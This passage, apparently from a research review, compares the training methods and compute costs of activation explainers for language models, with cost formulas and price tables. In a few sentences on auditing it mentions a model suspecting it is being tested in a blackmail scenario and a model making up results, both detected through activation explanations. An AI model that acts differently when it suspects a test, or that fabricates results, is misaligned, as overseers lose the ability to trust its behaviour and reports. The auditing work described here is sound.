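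In these runs, GRPO mostly improved reliability. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the original model solved 98% and the GRPO-trained models about 96%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Results from explainers of activations

No published study appears to compare best-of-n, expert iteration and policy gradients using the same explainer and validator. The closest is *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which compares DPO with fine-tuning on the best candidates alone. The explainer reads the activation at the end of a short text and tries to reproduce the text. A language model answers two questions from this reconstruction, one about the gist and one about a detail, and a judge scores the answers against the original text. The reward also includes the overlap in names and numbers.

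Eight reconstructions were sampled for each activation. One of two explainers was trained on the best ones, and the other was trained with DPO on pairs of the best and the worst. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
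| Best candidates only | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.6% |
| One round of DPO | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |

Fine-tuning on the winners achieved about 4% of DPO's gain on gist and 13% of its gain on detail, though the winners did slightly better on names and numbers. DPO's improvement was consistent across five random seeds. In the chain-of-thought experiments by Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning on the winners achieved about two-thirds of DPO's gain, so the value of rejected samples varies greatly between tasks.

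Repeating DPO raised the scores further but made the writing more repetitive. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the gist and detail scores rose from 0.458 to 0.608 over four rounds, while the share of repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, that share reached 55.5%. This happened even though Zhao and colleagues never used a repetitive candidate as the accepted text in a pair. DPO only trains the model to make the accepted text more probable relative to the rejected one, so probability can move to texts outside the pair.

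The explanations also lost information that the reward rarely tested. On summaries of patients' notes, the share of reconstructions that gave the patient's sex correctly fell from 96% to 70%, the same score as answering with no text. Different activations almost never produced identical outputs, so the explainer was not giving one stock answer for everything. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much samples for the same activation varied, and reranking depends on that variation.

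Bauer and colleagues had less success. They tried DPO on a finished activation oracle to reduce confabulation and vagueness, but training was hard to stabilize and often ended in mode collapse, where a model keeps producing a narrow set of outputs. They also tried reinforcement learning similar to GRPO, with a language model judging, among other things, whether answers were specific, insightful and not clearly wrong. This improved some test results and worsened others, and they weren't confident that the new oracle was more useful. They give no figures for either attempt and say they may have made poor set-up choices because they were short of time.

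They attribute the problem mainly to the judge, which could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria. The judge used by Zhao and colleagues had an easier task because it could compare a short answer with the original text. If the judge is the cause, changing the optimization method would not fix the problem.

Some failures arose in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Changes to the learning rate, or to the size and scaling of the small set of added weights being trained, could destabilize it. Training on one task at a time made the oracle forget the others, so Bauer and colleagues recommend drawing at least 10% of the data from other tasks at every stage. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

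The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* and the full paper report different results for another change, giving the oracle activations from several layers. The abstract lists this as a negative result because it lowered the training loss without much improvement on other tests. The full paper reports a modest gain on the team's own benchmark from using five neighbouring layers.

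## What each method costs and when training pays for itself

Best-of-n sampling generates many samples for each explanation, whereas expert iteration and reinforcement learning use much of their compute up front, in training. Which approach uses less compute overall depends mainly on how many things a team wants to explain and how much compute each validator call takes.

### A cost formula for all three methods

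For N items to explain, each with n sampled explanations,

total cost = C_train + N · n · (c_write + c_score)

C_train is the fixed cost of training the explainer, c_write is the cost of writing one explanation, and c_score is the cost of scoring it. These terms exclude the cost of building the validator because every method needs one.

For best-of-n with an untrained explainer, C_train is 0 and n is large. Expert iteration adds a fixed C_train but lowers the n needed to reach a given score. Policy-gradient training usually has the largest C_train, because every training step needs new scored samples. After this training, a team can publish the first explanation it samples, so n is 1 and no scoring is needed.

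Training pays for itself once N exceeds

N* = C_train / (cost per item without training − cost per item with training)

where both costs are for explanations of the same quality, or at least the same score.

### The bill for 458,752 neurons

Choi and colleagues reported the full cost of their 2024 database. Writing the descriptions took 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens of GPT-4o-mini and cost $15,951. Scoring them took 2,891 hours on A100 GPUs and cost $5,174. The total was about $0.046 per neuron.

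The team wrote and scored about 22.9 million descriptions, 25 for each of 917,504 polarities (positive and negative for every neuron). Each description cost about $0.00070 to write and $0.00023 to score. Writing one used about 2,200 input tokens but only 26 output tokens, so 96% of the writing cost came from having the model read the excerpts.

Each extra sample per polarity cost about $845 across the whole model. Going from 25 samples to 50 would have doubled the cost and, if scores were normally distributed, raised the expected best score by only about 0.28 standard deviations.

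These are 2024 prices. The writing cost matches the rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which CloudPrice's *Ft:gpt 4o Mini* lists at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists its cheapest current text model, gpt-6-luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. With the same token counts, writing would now cost about $5,400. GPU time has not become cheaper. The team paid about $1.79 per A100-hour, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.94 for November 2026. At that price, scoring would cost about $5,600. The total would be roughly half the 2024 total, and scoring would make up half of it instead of a quarter.

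Speed was a constraint as well as money. The fine-tuned Llama explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the database because API rate limits slowed them down less than their limited supply of GPUs.

### When distillation repaid its cost

The training data for the first distillation came from 200,000 scored samples: 50 for each of two polarities in 2,000 neurons. With 50 samples per polarity, the fine-tuned explainer matched the score that the original reached with about 150, saving about 100 samples per polarity. The savings therefore equaled the number of samples used to produce the training data after about 2,000 of the full job's 917,504 polarities, not counting the fine-tuning itself.

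This count assumes that every sample costs the same, but OpenAI charged twice as much for the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page lists the original at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If prompts were equally long, a scored sample cost about $0.00057 from the original explainer and $0.00092 from the fine-tuned one. On that assumption, the training data cost about $115, and the fine-tuned explainer saved about $0.040 per polarity ($0.046 for 50 samples instead of $0.086 for 150). Training would then pay for itself after about 2,900 polarities.

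Fine-tuning adds little to the cost. The training set has about 4,000 examples of 2,240 tokens each, or 9 million tokens in total. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), every organization got 2 million free training tokens a day for GPT-4o-mini until 23 September 2024. Even at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged to train the larger GPT-4o, fine-tuning would have cost $224 and moved break-even to about 8,500 polarities, less than 1% of the job.

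The database used 25 samples per polarity, not 50. If the original explainer would again have needed three times as many samples, distillation saved about $18,000 on the full job. The second distillation cost even less because its training descriptions came from the database the team had already built.

Training doesn't pay for itself on a small job. Explaining 500 polarities with 150 samples each from the original explainer would cost about $43, less than the training data alone. To repeat the training procedure, a new team would also need an open-weight explainer, because OpenAI closed fine-tuning on its platform to new users in May 2026.

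These savings are at equal simulation score, which may not mean equal quality.

### What reinforcement learning costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for natural language autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This would cost about $2,260 at Sarı's November 2026 median of $3.92 per GPU-hour, or about $1,610 at the March 2026 price of $2.80 from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

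The warm start requires substantial additional compute. Bazzani and Mossing trained on summaries for five positions in each of 100,000 documents, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write about 500,000 summaries. The reconstructor then had to score 1.02 million explanations over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

Much of the money spent on reinforcement learning may bring little improvement. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the Hugging Face user ceselder, reports the FVE at every tenth step of a run on six B200 GPUs. Each step took about 440 seconds and scored 4,032 explanations. At Sarı's median price of $7.99 per B200-hour, a step costs about $5.90.

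| Training steps | FVE | Cost | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 53.0% → 65.7% | $59 | $5 |
| 10 to 100 | 65.7% → 72.6% | $527 | $76 |
| 100 to 590 | 72.6% → 77.5% | $2,871 | $586 |

The first 100 steps of ceselder's run gave 80% of the gain for 17% of the money. Stopping there might not sacrifice much usefulness, since some of Bazzani and Mossing's auditing tests stopped improving or got worse after their first 100 iterations. However, the steps aren't equivalent, because ceselder used about twice as many activations per step as they did. ceselder guesses that the checkpoint from step 300 is the most useful.

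Supervised training can take far less compute when suitable targets exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the text just before an activation, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about activations. These models often did about as well as models that started from a natural language autoencoder, and took less compute. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains models to explain autoencoder features, the largest runs used a 27-billion-parameter model and took about two hours on four A100s, or about 8 GPU-hours.

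### Why the two bills are not comparable

The $21,125 bought a finished catalogue of descriptions, whereas the $2,260 covered most of the training of a tool that reads activations from one layer of one model, before it had produced any explanations. The validators also differ, and there is no way to convert a simulation score into an FVE. The two figures therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is the cheaper method.

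There is no untrained baseline for calculating a break-even point, because even best-of-n would need the warm-started explainer. To calculate when reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile, someone would need to measure how fast that explainer's best-of-n FVE rises with n.

The closest comparison on equal hardware comes from another field. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model to check whether captions match images. Offline distillation from an external judge took 72.9 GPU-hours, including 27.6 to generate the training data. Online self-play, in which the model generated its own training examples as it learned, took 88.0 GPU-hours, only 21% more, although it generated five times as many tokens per source example. Generating fresh samples therefore doesn't always take a prohibitive amount of GPU time, at least for a model of this size that acts as its own validator.

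### Paying for each activation

A neuron needs to be described only once, but every token of every transcript has a new activation vector to explain. The autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million output tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

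Auditors can explain a sample of tokens instead, but they may miss what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 tokens per transcript in a blackmail scenario. Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in those explanations than in the model's own text, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window of tokens and explaining the average. A window of 16 tokens cuts the number of explanations by a factor of 16. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. A secret word showed up mostly at the first token of the response, so wider windows hid it. Signs that a model had made up a result appeared throughout the invented passage, and wider windows revealed them more often until the window was longer than the passage.

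A trained explainer can also be reused on several models, which spreads the training compute across them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explainers transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

### When scoring dominates the bill

Choi and colleagues could use best-of-25 because their small simulator took little compute to run. Other validators take much more. In detection, a scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones fit the explanation. Embedding scoring compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages.

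| Validator | Cost per 100,000 explanations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator, Choi and colleagues | $23 |
| Embedding, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | $50 |
| Detection with the scorer Jev, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | $58 |
| Detection, standard method (estimate from the same paper) | $588 |
| Simulation with Jev | $931 |
| Simulation, standard method (estimate) | $3,600 |

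The figures date from 2024 and 2026 and use different amounts of test text, so only the large differences are meaningful. At $3,600 per 100,000 descriptions, scoring the 22.9 million in the neuron database would have cost about $826,000 instead of $5,174.

A cheaper validator can agree with human scores better than an expensive one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared several validators with human scores and found the highest rank correlation, 0.69, for fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the explanation. Simulation reached 0.60 and detection 0.59, and both fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. The paper suggests using embeddings to filter out bad explanations first. If a cheap validator reduces 25 candidates to three, the expensive one scores 88% fewer explanations, but any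 good explanations the cheap one rejected are lost.

When scoring makes up most of the cost, distillation can pay off sooner because the higher price of writing with a fine-tuned model no longer matters. Break-even for the neuron descriptions returns to about 2,000 polarities. Policy-gradient training becomes harder to justify because it requires scoring so many explanations. With the 20-minute test that Sun and colleagues used, scoring 1.02 million explanations would take about 340,000 GPU-hours.

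He and colleagues tested at most 48,000 proposed behaviours, each with two rewrites, to build the DPO pairs for RewardExplainer. Training raised the pass rate from 32% to 48% for one explainer and reward model. If attempts were independent, finding one behaviour that passes would take 3.1 tests on average before training and 2.1 after it. A team that kept testing until a behaviour passed would save about one test per pair of responses, so it might have to explain about 47,000 response pairs before it saved as many tests as training had used. A team that stopped testing after training would reach that point much sooner, but about half of its behaviours would fail.

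Validation takes longest when humans do it. At one minute per judgement, 1.02 million judgements would take 17,000 hours. Shu and colleagues trained a simulator on 21,263 human decisions, which would take about 350 hours at the same pace. Once trained, such a simulator can judge new samples without further human decisions.

Judges that need more compute per call can also be added late in training. Bazzani and Mossing added a fact-checking judge for the final 50 iterations and had it read all eight explanations of an activation in one call. It needed 12,800 calls, compared with the 1.02 million less compute-intensive reconstructions run before it was added.

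### Costs side by side

The dollar figures for neurons are per polarity and use the 2024 prices.

| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per item explained | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with the original explainer | None | n · (c_write + c_score); $0.086 for n = 150 | n per item |
| One round of expert iteration, then best-of-n | About $115 for the neuron data, plus fine-tuning | Same formula with a smaller n; $0.046 for n = 50 | 200,000 in training, then n per item |
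| Offline DPO (RewardExplainer) | Warm start, up to 96,000 rewrites, and training | c_write for a single untested list | Up to 48,000 tests in training, then none |
| Policy gradient (natural language autoencoders) | Warm start, plus 576 H100-hours for Gemma-3-27B | c_write for about 500 output tokens | 1.02 million in 500 iterations for Qwen3-8B, then none |
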